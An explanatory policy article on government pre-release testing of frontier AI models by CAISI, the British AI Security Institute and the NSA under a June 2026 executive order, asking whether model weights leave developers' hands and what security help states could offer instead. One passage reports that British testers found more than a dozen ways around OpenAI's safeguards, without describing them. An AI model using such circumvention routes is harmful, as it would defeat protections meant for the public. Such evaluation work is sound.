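CAISI and the AI Security Institute, its larger British counterpart, both depend on agreements with developers. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

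NIST didn't explain whose machines hold the model during a classified test. A classified network at the developer's site would need no second copy, while one at a government laboratory probably would. In older accounts, from September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described giving the two institutes other kinds of access, including to model versions without safeguards and prototypes of new filters. OpenAI also showed the British testers the written reasoning of a program that monitors for misuse. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of ways around OpenAI's safeguards. Neither company described handing over weights.

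IAPS adds that the existing American agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. The most capable internal models could go untested, so IAPS wants CAISI to negotiate access to them too.

Both institutes' positions weakened during 2026. CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. IAPS thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million.

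The British institute has more money but less influence over American companies. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two developers' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A foreign government without a copy of a model can lose the ability to test it as soon as the developer stops cooperating. A government that already had a copy could keep testing it, but only until a newer model replaced it.

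### Thirty days under the June order

The President's order of 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), set up a separate route. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

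CAISI has no named role in this. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A source told Axios for *AI+ Government* that CAISI was instructed to take down the announcement of its May agreements soon after making it.

The order never mentions weights, so "access" could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights on the government's. The order requires terms for cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those terms would be essential if officials held the weights, but they would also make sense if officials only had an account with the model's safeguards turned off.

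Those terms belong in the framework that the White House finished in August and decided not to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the final version told Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026) that it leaves out open models and that models under review would be kept in "high-security environments" with detailed logs of who uses them. They did not say whose environments these would be. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early ones, which keeps some unfinished checkpoints out of the process but also prevents officials from seeing them.

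The NSA hasn't clarified this. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models" but wouldn't say which companies were taking part. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported in *Tim Kosiba* that access could mean using a service that the company hosts or running a model in a government-controlled environment. The second would normally put the weights on government machines.

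So the public doesn't know whether weights leave the developer for these reviews. They have left for other purposes, since Los Alamos runs o3 and the Defense Department has run Claude on its own systems. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

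Whether the government takes custody of model weights matters more as releases speed up. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If five developers each released a covered model every 49 days and each review took the full 30 days, officials would be reviewing three models at a time on average. If every review involved a copy, the government would nearly always hold the weights of some frontier models, even if it deleted each copy on time.

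Officials could reveal where the weights are without revealing their tests. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret assessment methods. The government could similarly announce that testers work only on developers' machines, or that it deletes every copy within 30 days. Foreign spies would learn little from the first announcement, but the second would tell them that the government holds copies they could try to steal.

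One reason for secrecy may be that the reviews have purposes beyond safety. A Semafor columnist argues that their real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including for offensive hacking. If so, a month of testing on someone else's machines might not satisfy the NSA. An agency that wants to use a model in secret operations has good reason to hide its questions from the developer, and the simplest way to do that is to run its own copy.

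The reviews may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The December report has no named sources for its main claims. He also writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because China might steal it, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The government can receive such warnings without holding a copy of a model, as long as developers are willing to give them.

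### Help that leaves the weights where they are

A state can warn developers about particular spies and also help them watch their networks for intruders. IAPS proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to provide voluntary threat detection and analysis for frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights.

The NSA already offers defence contractors free services of this kind. One of them checks the internet addresses a company's computers try to reach and blocks those the agency considers malicious. At an AI developer, this could prevent malware from receiving outside instructions. The company would reveal which addresses its machines contact, which is somewhat sensitive but doesn't include the weights. The service wouldn't stop a thief who used an address the NSA didn't know about.

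Developers can already draw on some shared help. Under the June order, the government created Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects reports of software flaws found by AI, checks them and distributes fixes (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Developers benefit because they run much of the same software as everyone else. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents. Neither measure is designed to protect weights specifically, but both cost developers little.

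Government teams can carry out test attacks on a decoy file, and vetting staff requires even less access to the model. The developer would send an applicant's details to an agency and get back a yes or no. Operators of American nuclear power plants already have to send workers' fingerprints to the FBI before letting them move around sensitive areas alone. Congress would probably have to authorise something similar for AI developers, with a way for applicants to challenge mistakes. It would also have to decide what to do about foreign engineers, about whom American records may contain almost nothing.

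The secure-inference pilot that IAPS proposes would address how to serve a model to many users while keeping its weights sealed, a part of the problem that neither vetting nor warnings can solve. The pilot could start with a few hundred users and a low cap on outgoing data, then raise both until security or service began to suffer. Government testers could be among those users, which would show whether they can do their work through the same sealed system.
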